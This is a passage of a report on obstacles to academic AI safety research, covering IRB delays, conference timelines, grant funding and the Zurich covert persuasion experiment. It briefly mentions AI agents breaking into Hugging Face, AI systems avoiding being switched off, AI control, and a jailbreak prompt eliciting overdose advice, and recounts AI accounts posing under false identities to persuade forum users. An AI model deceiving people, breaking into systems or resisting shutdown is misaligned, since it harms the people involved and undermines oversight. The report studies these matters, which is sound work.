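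Review by the full ethics board is rare. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 67% of reviews were exempt, 23% were expedited and 3% went to the full board, according to the university's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

The table shows the typical number of days from application to decision. The figures for the University of Michigan's health and behavioural science board come from the university's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025), and those for Boston University's medical campus come from that university's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026). The last row gives the median for institutions accredited by AAHRPP, which certifies review programs, as listed in Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025).

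| Institution | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, year to June 2025 | 10.5 | 33 | 55 |
| Boston, third quarter of 2026 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| Accredited institutions | 10 | 18 | 42 |

Approving an exempt study takes about ten days, or 8% of the 123 days that the median foundation-model project takes. Full review at Michigan takes almost half as long as the median project. A student can test her models while she waits for approval, so review delays her only if she finishes testing first.

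Some researchers wait much longer. A quarter of full-board reviews at Boston took more than 41 days, and one took 109. Michigan's typical wait for full review reached 157.5 days in 2022, and its wait for expedited review rose from 18 days to 33 in one year. Researchers account for some of the delay. One expedited study at Boston spent 101 days with the researcher, while no expedited study there spent more than 40 days with the IRB.

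Researchers at Boston seem fairly content. In the first half of 2026, they agreed in 91% of survey responses that the review time was acceptable. But the university surveys researchers only after a decision, which leaves out anyone who gave up before then.

Review can also change a study's design. If the student lets real patients act on false medical advice, the board is unlikely to consider the experiment harmless. She could ask participants to advise a fictional patient instead. That design would probably be approved faster, but she would learn less about what people do when their own health is at stake.

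### What safety researchers report

Bo and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much ethics review hampers safety researchers. In a study published in August 2026, they asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71% of them in academia, how severely twelve obstacles had affected their ability to do research with people. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Compliance with ethics rules averaged 1.0, about the same as worries over publication and careers.

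Technical researchers rated ethics compliance at 1.6 as an obstacle, compared with 0.95 for governance researchers and 0.67 for sociotechnical researchers (a group that includes psychologists and specialists in human-computer interaction). The ten philosophers and other normative researchers rated it at 0.57. Even technical researchers rated six other obstacles higher, including not knowing how to carry out a human study.

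Inexperience probably explains much of the difference. Sociotechnical researchers do more human studies and were far less unsure about the methods, so they probably know what an IRB requires. But the difference could also arise because people who find ethics review tiresome choose technical work to avoid it.

These ratings apply only to human studies, and they may understate the problem. The question was marked "if applicable", and people who had never attempted a human study may have rated review low because they had never dealt with an IRB. This can't explain the whole pattern, since the sociotechnical researchers had the most experience and still rated review lower than technical researchers did.

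The high rating for lack of time may also reflect some of the delay from ethics review. One of the 17 researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed said that waiting for ethics approval can disrupt a project's continuity. Other interviewees described problems that a faster IRB wouldn't solve, such as fraudulent participants, advisers who opposed human studies, and a $300,000 experiment that collapsed when a grant fell through.

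The survey respondents were more interested in field studies than in laboratory experiments because they wanted to see how people behave in real settings. Ethics review is most difficult for field studies, especially when telling people about the experiment would change their behaviour.

### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with ChangeMyView users who did not know they were in an experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the most promising one, and the system posted it from an account that appeared to belong to a person. The system tailored some replies to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. The accounts posted more than 1,500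 comments.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it ended. The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. Those checks clearly didn't treat false identities as harmful. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience that an AI could not have had.

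The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee warned the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. After complaints, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and argued that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The researchers then decided not to publish.

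In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said a committee should allow a study without consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the intrusion. She said researchers should afterwards tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. For the Reddit study, she would also have required the moderators' permission. She thought the AI's posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study too risky, but admitted she might not have predicted it.

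American rules are similar. An IRB can waive consent only if the study poses minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. The Zurich team had a reasonable argument that its study met the last condition. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* shows that researchers can study AI persuasion with consent, but volunteers who know they are in an experiment may react differently from people arguing on their usual forum.

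The experiment is a strong argument for review because much of the harm fell on people other than the researchers. Users had confided in accounts that were lying to them, and Sara Gilbert, a Cornell researcher, asked whether people would still trust the forum. The moderators had worked with researchers before and told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help those who asked first.

Weak review also did little to help the research. Horizons reports that the AI was three to six times as successful as humans at changing people's minds, but the team withdrew its paper. A binding decision might have forced the researchers to negotiate with the moderators or choose another method, and they might then have had publishable results. A spokeswoman told Swissinfo that Zurich's ethics committee intended to review future studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments.

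### Organisations without a review board

A company or nonprofit that takes no federal research money can usually test a persuasive chatbot on people without IRB review. This can save time, but three of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that the lack of formal ethics review made human studies harder in nonprofits and companies, especially when the research was risky. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit, responded by funding student fellowships at universities.

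For this kind of research, an IRB can therefore be an advantage. A university can offer independent review to a company that has millions of users, or to a nonprofit that has money but no review board. The UK AI Security Institute has its own board, and some commercial IRBs review outside studies for a fee, so universities aren't the only source of review. But a company that studies its own product has an interest in the result, so readers have more reason to trust a study that a university designed and reviewed.

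### Research that could help someone build a weapon

IRBs protect the people in a study. Under the Common Rule, they aren't supposed to weigh the long-range effects of applying the study's findings. If a researcher tests whether a chatbot helps novices plan laboratory work, the IRB considers the novices' safety and privacy, but it isn't supposed to judge whether the published paper could help a terrorist.

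Biology has separate rules for dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful purposes. On July 20, 2026, the United States replaced its 2024 policy on such research with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Such research could seriously harm society by making a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment.

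If a project might meet that definition, the university has to assess its risks and benefits and write a plan to keep it within the rules. An independent federal body then advises the funding agency, ideally within 90 days. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. It applies once somebody proposes to use the results to make or modify a dangerous agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will also set up a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

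A researcher can therefore ask a chatbot thousands of questions about viruses without going through this review. Training a protein model with and without viral data is also allowed, though a biologist seeking federal funding for it may have to declare in writing that it isn't gain-of-function research. Building one of the viruses the model designs, to see whether it works, may require review or make the project ineligible for funding.

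Institutional biosafety committees at universities don't review chatbot tests either, because they oversee laboratory work with engineered genetic material and pathogens. The new policy encourages universities to put some committee members on the panels that will assess gain-of-function risks, but it doesn't extend those panels' review to AI evaluations.

For now, the rules mainly delay projects that include laboratory work. The National Institutes of Health announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the new system was ready. The policy set deadlines of October 18 for the federal review body and November 17 for guidance to universities, which have until January 16, 2027, to set up their own panels.

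Researchers who only evaluate AI models avoid these delays, but they have no committee whose job is to advise them. If a model gives a researcher accurate instructions for making a pathogen, she has to decide how much to publish, perhaps with help from colleagues, the model's developer or a journal editor.

### Ways to speed up review

Faster exempt review would help the largest number of human studies, but it could save each one only about ten days. A typical expedited study would start 15 days sooner if Michigan's board matched the median for accredited institutions.

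Some universities already let researchers classify the simplest studies themselves. These "self-determinations" involve no wait, and Michigan's waiting times exclude them, but they rely on researchers to recognise risk. The Zurich team, for example, read every comment before posting it and still considered the experiment acceptable.

Standard protocols would probably help technical researchers most. An IRB could pre-approve a template for common chatbot experiments, with a consent form, limits on sensitive topics and a plan for participants who become upset. The template could also let researchers switch to a newer model without another application. Bo and colleagues recommend guidance on ethics compliance for technical researchers who have never run a human study. A covert experiment on a public forum would still need individual review.

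Shared boards would help when several institutions collaborate. American rules already require most federally funded studies at several US sites to use a single IRB, but an international project like *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which had reviewers in Britain and the United States, still has to satisfy more than one body. A shared board could also serve nonprofits and employ AI specialists, who might have asked the Zurich team what identities its models were likely to invent. It would need enough applications to justify its cost, but too many at once could delay reviews.

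Kaushik and colleagues want federal officials to clarify when information is "about" a person, which could spare many red-teaming projects an IRB application. They also want to close a loophole that lets one team collect data from paid workers and release it in anonymised form, and a second team then analyse the workers' behaviour, without either team needing IRB approval. Under their proposal, the first team would need approval before releasing the data, so some AI researchers would have to deal with an IRB for the first time.

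## Do academics value safety research, and can they publish it?

More compute, deeper access and faster ethics review only help academics who want to study AI safety. If most academics would rather work on something else, these improvements will change little.

### What AI researchers think of safety

In early 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or to ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested.

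That is just under a quarter, and the share among AI researchers in general was probably lower. Gates asked the question less often when someone had already rejected the arguments for worrying about advanced AI. Gates also says few people replied to the invitations, which biased the sample towards friendly people.

Almost all the interested researchers said they would first need more knowledge, a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often had other priorities or felt too far from the forefront of the subject. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. There are many more examples now than in 2022, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A shortage of concrete questions is easier to fix than a lack of interest. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes a 2021 survey in which academics wanted reading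 lists and project ideas much more than people in industry did, though only 31 academics answered that question.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Most (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often wastes time. But 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. Someone with those views can approve of safety research and still see no reason to do it. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, so the 42% figure may well be lower today.

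Many of the experts knew little about the field's ideas. Among academics, 70% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The figure was 63% for "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 30% for the alignment problem.

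Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation may also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

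Field tested persuasion more directly by giving each person one of four passages at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Readers found Russell the most convincing, but no passage changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so Field could have missed a moderate effect.

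Gates's interviews may have had more effect. Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. A long conversation could plausibly achieve more than a short passage, but these are self-reports from a friendly sample, with no comparison group.

Publications are better evidence of what researchers are willing to work on, and many more of them have been about safety since 2022. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. It counted 48 safety papers in 2022, or 1.0% of the total, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, not yet including that year's NeurIPS. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on its list,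 which includes the major AI companies. Most of the growth therefore came from people outside the established safety field.

Some of these researchers may have relabelled work they would have done anyway, since interpretability and robustness have uses beyond safety. But relabelling alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase. Lack of interest probably kept many academics out of safety research in 2022, though it is a much weaker explanation today.

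### Safety and ethics

Academics who do care about the harms of AI are often on one side of a dispute between AI safety and AI ethics. According to Roytburg, critics of safety research say its focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention away from people AI already harms, while critics of ethics research say calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

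There is also prejudice between safety and ethics researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists stereotypes such as safety researchers all putting the far future first and ethics researchers denying what AI can do. Bo and colleagues cite scholars who say that safety's ties to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, have made the field ideologically uniform and shut out other people.

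Relations between safety groups and universities have similar problems. The founders of the new Alignment Journal wrote that existing academic venues can be "slow, opaque, myopic". When they announced the journal on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, a reader warned that the post assumed the forum's worldview and that other academics might feel it wasn't addressed to them. One founder replied that "it's just how we tend to talk" and promised more conventional wording (*An alignment journal coming soon*). Marius Hobbhahn, who discussed AI safety with more than 100 academics as a doctoral student, advised explaining the ideas without trying to convert people, and sending them papers that other academics already respect.

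These are anecdotes, but two studies have tried to measure the divide between safety and ethics. In Roytburg's data, 83% of collaborations were between authors on the same side, but about half of authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both. Roytburg also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two sides, and concluded that the connection was fragile. But the figure was still 53% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" were shuffled at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors and has little to do with the dispute.

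Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify how 3,536 papers dealt with the other field. It labelled 95.4% as disengaged, but a paper could get that label just by not mentioning the other field, and a paper about model internals may have no reason to discuss ethics. Only 32 papers, fewer than 1%, were openly hostile. Published papers therefore ignore the other field far more often than they attack it. This can still waste effort, because each field reinvents methods that the other already has.

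### Conference deadlines and new models

In machine learning, conferences matter more than journals, and most conferences accept papers once a year. The dates below come from ICML's timetable and *Conference Information* on MyHuiban, a listing site.

| | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for papers | January 28 | May 4 |
| Decision | April 30 | September 24 |
| Days from deadline to decision | 92 | 143 |
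| Conference | July | from December 6 |

Most papers are rejected the first time they are submitted. ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions in 2026, or 26.6%. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 24.5% of 21,575 submissions. If a paper has a one-in-four chance each time, its chance of getting in within three attempts is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The actual chance will be higher or lower depending on how strong the paper is.

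Suppose the student with the medical chatbots submitted her paper to ICML in January 2026 and ICML rejected it. She then had four days to revise it for NeurIPS. If NeurIPS also rejected it, she could resubmit it to ICML by the next deadline, January 22 (Huang, Mairal and colleagues, *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*). ICML 2027 starts on July 31, eighteen months after she first submitted the paper.

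AI companies release models much faster than that. In July 2026, OpenAI was offering academics GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and by mid-October it had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A NeurIPS paper submitted in May about OpenAI's best public model was therefore out of date well before the conference in December.

*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured this delay for 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online, and the median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) also found a growing delay, which averaged about a year and a half by the second quarter of 2026. It would have been over two and a half years if medical researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023, so they are switching to newer models, but too slowly to stop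 the delay from growing.

Most of the publications in the first study were journal articles, and the second covers only medicine, so safety papers at conferences are probably more current. Peer review also explains only part of the delay, since ICML's 92 days are less than a fifth of 474. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examined evaluations in applied fields, found that the typical paper's models were already well behind the best public model when the researchers tested them. The gap was smaller in papers that stated the test date, but only 18.4% of full-text papers did so. Faster review can't help a researcher who started with an old model because it was cheaper or easier to get.

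The delay matters most when a paper's main result is a number, such as how often a chatbot gives in to a user. If the student's paper explains why chatbots give in, the explanation may well hold for newer models, and she can check it on them before the conference.

### What reviewers reward

No published figures show whether conferences reject safety papers more often than others, because counts of safety papers include only accepted ones. The conferences' review criteria give some idea of which kinds of safety research will be harder to publish. ICLR asks reviewers to judge whether a paper is correct and whether its finding is "new, unexpected, and important", and describes the second judgement as entirely subjective.

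Reviewers may reject a replication because it isn't new, or a negative result because it doesn't seem unexpected or important. To find out how often this happens, somebody could classify ICLR's rejected papers, which are public, in the same way as the accepted ones.

Repeated tests of new models may also be harder to publish. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues announced measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. The measures respond to a surge in papers, many written with AI. But a group that repeats the same safety test on every new model could seem to be producing such contributions, even though the test is useful because it is repeated regularly.

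Reviewers don't object to closed models in general. Dong and colleagues found that almost half of the language-processing papers published since 2023 used one, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 286 papers on red-teaming.

Conceptual research is the hardest kind of safety research to publish. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the same count, 27 were on agent theory and 26 on policy. ICML and NeurIPS have separate tracks for position papers, which argue for a view and need no experiments. In 2025, the NeurIPS track accepted 40 of about 500 eligible papers, or 8%, a third of the main track's rate. The track was a pilot that year, so later rates may differ.

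People from other disciplines face a further barrier. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, so their overall chance of acceptance was about three-eighths of the usual. Many of these papers were low-quality or largely AI-generated, so the figures aren't evidence of bias against outsiders.

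ICLR 2027 lets each author submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. ICLR acknowledges that this may limit established researchers from other fields. A psychologist who studies how chatbots change people's decisions can avoid the limit by working with a machine-learning researcher, but divisions between fields make such a partner harder to find.

### Credit for reports and forum posts

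Much influential safety research never goes to a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. Because so much new work appears as preprints and blog posts, they added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. Only 9 of the 2,328 conference papers are about AI control, which develops ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Another 5 are about model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

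An academic who publishes in this way reaches safety researchers quickly but gets little formal credit. ICLR points out that institutions use peer-reviewed publications to help decide who gets jobs, tenure, grants and compute. Alignment Journal's founders add that workshop papers don't count as formal publications for career purposes, and that experts get no reward for reviewing a forum post. The founders have an interest in making this criticism because they want people to use their journal, but a doctoral student can easily check it against her department's rules.

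The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI was probably among the most informative pieces of safety research of 2026, and it appeared as a report within weeks. A professor who had spent the same time on it would have had a well-known report but no peer-reviewed paper.

Academics also lose readers. Field recruited mostly NeurIPS authors, and conferences draw reviewers from the same kind of people. If 70% of academics barely know what instrumental convergence is, an author who builds on a forum discussion of it must explain and defend the idea from the beginning. A reviewer who doesn't read the forums may also credit a paper with an idea posted there years earlier.

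Reviewers have good reasons to be careful with such sources. Readers of the journal's announcement noted that companies can choose to report only their successes and that safety researchers can pick the most alarming failures. Peer review doesn't prevent this, but it lets someone outside the project ask what the paper leaves out.

It isn't clear how many academics these problems deter. Bo and colleagues report low ratings for worries about publication and careers, but those ratings apply only to human studies.

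### Findings that could help attackers

Researchers face pressure to delay publishing some results, or to withhold them entirely. If the student discovers a prompt that makes several chatbots explain how to plan an overdose, publishing it immediately could hurt people. The usual compromise is a confidentiality period, such as the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues propose.

The 90-day wait can fit a conference timetable. If she had reported the flaw on the day of ICML's 2026 deadline, the 90 days would have ended on April 28, two days before the decision. ICML's reviewers read submissions in confidence, so the wait would only have stopped her from posting a preprint early.

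A stricter company might object even to her showing the flaw to reviewers. She would then have had to wait until April 28 and submit to NeurIPS, which would have moved the decision on her paper from April 30 to September 24. ICLR discusses submissions in public, so she would have to wait to submit there in any case. While she waited, another group could publish the same flaw first. For a student close to finishing her doctorate, a delay of five months can mean applying for jobs without the paper. An open-ended restriction, like the one in Anthropic's bug bounty rules, would be worse because she couldn't plan around it.

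A fixed period works best for flaws that a company can repair. It helps little with a cheap way to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. The student then has to decide which details to leave out permanently, and reviewers may complain that nobody can reproduce her work.

Apart from anecdotes like those Longpre and colleagues collected, there is little evidence on how much confidentiality holds back academic research.

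### Preprints, rolling review and a new journal

Preprints are the easiest way to publish faster. *When Technology Outruns Science* reports that in 2023, the models in preprints had a median age of 142 days, compared with 261 days in journal articles. The comparison includes only 35 preprints, and their authors may also have worked faster in other ways. A preprint also establishes who had an idea first. But it doesn't assure a hiring committee that the work has passed peer review, so most academics will still submit the paper to a journal or conference.

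Journals with rolling review take submissions year-round, so authors don't have to wait for the next deadline. Publishing in one used to mean missing the audience at a conference, but NeurIPS now invites some journal authors to present their work. Its 2026 program includes 88 journal papers, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. This route is useful for a safety paper that has just missed a deadline, but it is small compared with the main track, which accepted 5,290 papers in 2025.

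The Alignment Journal aims eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. It plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, though some, including many government employees and foreign students, can't accept the money. Each accepted paper will come with a second abstract, in which a reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The journal began by inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open to everyone in October 2026, so it is too early to judge whether payment produces faster or better reviews.

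Alignment Journal suits the research that conferences publish least. It asks for theory, conceptual arguments and negative results, including attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason. But it rejects benchmarks without review, along with evaluations that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance, and it doesn't yet plan to support replications of experiments. The student's measurements of medical chatbots would probably not qualify, and her experiment with people would fall under human–AI interaction, which the journal is currently unlikely to review.

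The journal is also unlikely to consider research on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI, so it won't bring the safety and ethics communities together. Roytburg recommends joint conference tracks in which technical and social scientists write papers together and mixed panels review them. Such a track would suit the student's project, because reviewing it fairly requires both someone who knows how to train a language model and someone who knows how patients make decisions.

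## Is there enough grant money for academic safety research?

A professor who wants to study AI safety and can publish the results still needs money to pay her group. Most of a grant pays for doctoral students for four to six years each, a postdoc (a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate) and sometimes an engineer. The university also charges overhead, a percentage of most other costs that pays for buildings, administration and legal compliance.

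The table shows a year's budget for a small group. The salaries and prices are illustrative round figures for a large American research university, and the 55% overhead rate is within the usual range for federal grants.

| Item | Yearly cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stipends and benefits for two doctoral students | $100,000 | 17% |
| Tuition for both students | $40,000 | 7% |
| Postdoc, with benefits | $95,000 | 16% |
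| Half-time engineer, with benefits | $85,000 | 14% |
| One month of the professor's summer pay, with benefits | $20,000 | 3% |
| Compute and API fees | $50,000 | 8% |
| Travel, publication and payments to participants | $15,000 | 2% |
| Overhead at 55% of everything except tuition | $201,000 | 33% |
| Total | $606,000 | 100% |

Compute, including overhead, accounts for about an eighth of the total, so even with free computing time from a program such as NAIRR, the professor would still need to raise over $500,000 a year. A theory group that needs neither GPUs nor an engineer would cost about a third less. Each doctoral student costs $97,500 a year with overhead, or $390,000 to $585,000 for a whole doctorate.

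One ordinary federal grant won't cover this. The National Science Foundation's (NSF) average award in fiscal 2025 was $260,362, according to Monmouth University. That is probably a yearly figure, because Grant Witness' *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (2026) reports that the total budgets of new awards in fiscal 2025 came to about $6 billion, or roughly $700,000 each. NSF's core computing grants typically provide $150,000 to $250,000 a year for up to four years (Granted AI's *Complete Guide to NSF AI Funding 2026*). The group would need about three of these grants at once.

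### Fewer grants, more spending

Those grants have become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that in the fiscal year ending September 2025, NSF's success rate fell from 26% to 19% and the number of new grants fell by about 20%, although the agency's total funding held steady. Together with Monmouth's count of 43,532 proposals, these figures imply that applications rose by roughly 8%, so most of the fall in the success rate came from NSF making fewer awards.

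To keep three four-year grants running, the professor has to win three every four years. A professor with average odds had to write about three proposals a year at the old success rate and has to write about four at the new one. Allen and Taufer point out that overhead doesn't pay for the time spent on failed proposals. Universities with fewer support staff also leave more of the work to the professor. Safety researchers in Bo and colleagues' survey rated lack of time and lack of funding as the two worst obstacles to human studies, and a low success rate makes both worse.

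Fiscal 2026 was worse. By mid-September, two weeks before the year ended, NSF had made about 6,200 grants, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that (Quinn 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (Zhang 2026) found that astronomy grants had fallen by half and physics grants by about 13%. Because losses vary this much by field, the overall figure is a poor guide to what happened in computing. In August, NSF released twelve new calls worth over $1.5 billion, with a mix of long awards and short, rapid ones (NSF), but researchers can't pay salaries from this money until NSF selects the winners.

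Yet computing departments are spending more on research. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* followed 57 American departments that award doctorates and found that their median research spending rose about 50%, from $6.6 million in 2020 to $10.0 million in 2025. Consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over those years, so the real increase was about a fifth. Departments spend a grant over several years, so the 2025 figures largely reflect grants won before the success rate fell.

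The recent growth went mainly to departments that already spent the most. Between 2024 and 2025, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while the median rose 16% and the 10th and 25th percentiles stayed almost flat. A safety researcher at a large, well-funded department may not have noticed tighter funding, whereas one at a small department has had little growth to offset inflation.

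Universities have responded by admitting fewer students. *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026) reports that 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students in fall 2026 than a year earlier. *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the number of these fellowships, which support a student for three years, is expected to fall from nearly 2,600 in 2026 to 1,500 in 2027. Both figures cover all the sciences, but doctoral students do much of the work in academic AI safety too.

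### Programs for safety research

NSF's only dedicated program for AI safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), has closed. It offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The second and last round supported 11 projects with $10.9 million (Cooper 2024). At $10 million a year, the program equaled less than 1.5% of the more than $700 million NSF invests annually in AI (NSF's *Super Intelligence*). Safety researchers can still apply for ordinary computing grants. Many have won them, judging by the Federation of American Scientists' estimate that 10–15% of NSF's AI funding supported safety-related work.

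The likely successor is a narrower joint program between NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced that the program will support university research on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack, covering 15 challenges chosen for their importance to national security. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, gives project sizes of $750,000 to $3 million, and Granted AI adds that projects will last a year, but DARPA's announcement contains neither figure. The nonprofit-run forum that will distribute the money was due to start in summer 2026, but in October DARPA's *AI Forge* web page still described the forum as upcoming.

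The table lists the main sources of money specifically for safety. The figures for Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation, and the yearly totals for Coefficient Giving, come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Funder or program | Money | Awards | Terms | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, 2023–24 | 11 in the second round | Up to $800,000 over 3 years or $1.5 million over 4 | Closed |
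| AI Forge | Total not announced | None announced | Reportedly $750,000 to $3 million for a year | Being set up |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million | Closed |
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | At most £4 million | 20 | Up to £200,000 | Awards made |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million in 2025, $1 billion expected in 2026 | 226 in 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million in its 2025 technical call | Accepts applications |
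| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025, $20 million expected in 2026 | 27 in 2025 | Average about $370,000 | Accepts applications |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million expected in 2026 | None in 2025 | Not announced | New funder |

The UK AI Security Institute runs both British programs. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants pay for work on protecting infrastructure and services that use AI, such as hospitals (AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*). The Alignment Project is larger and open to researchers in any country. Its partners include Canada's AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that runs that institute's grants for academics.

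Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025) is by far the largest funder on the list. Its totals include policy work, training programs and grants to nonprofits, so they don't show how much universities received. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 for technical safety, security and building up the field. The bulletin's figures for the next two years may use a broader definition, but the growth is too large for that to explain all of it.

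### Are good proposals going unfunded?

The best evidence that money is short comes from the Alignment Project. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded, well below NSF's 19% success rate.

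The project started with just over £15 million, and new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, added £12 million. At an average grant of about £450,000, the extra money was enough for roughly 27 of the 60 projects. All 60 had passed expert review, but without the new partners, the institute would have had to turn many of them down or give everyone less. The low success rate is less informative about whether good work went unfunded, because an open call for up to £1 million attracts weak applications as well as strong ones.

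Staff at Coefficient Giving, by contrast, argue in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the field has too few people who can find and assess projects, and too few who can start new organisations. They mention that some of the donors they advise have billions to give. The post is a job advertisement, so they had reason to stress the need for staff, but the funder's behaviour fits their argument. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it planned to spend about $40 million in 2025 through *A Call for AI Safety Research* and offered substantially more if it received enough good applications.

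If grantmakers are the scarce resource, a professor with a good proposal can go unfunded while a donor has money left over. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that uses $12 million from Open Philanthropy to make grants to academics, considered only researchers nominated by established experts because it lacked the capacity to evaluate more (FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*). A psychologist with no contacts in the field is unlikely to be nominated. A shortage of reviewers also favours large grants, which take less staff time per dollar. Coefficient Giving's 226 grants averaged about $1.8 million, three times the yearly cost of the small group in the budget above.

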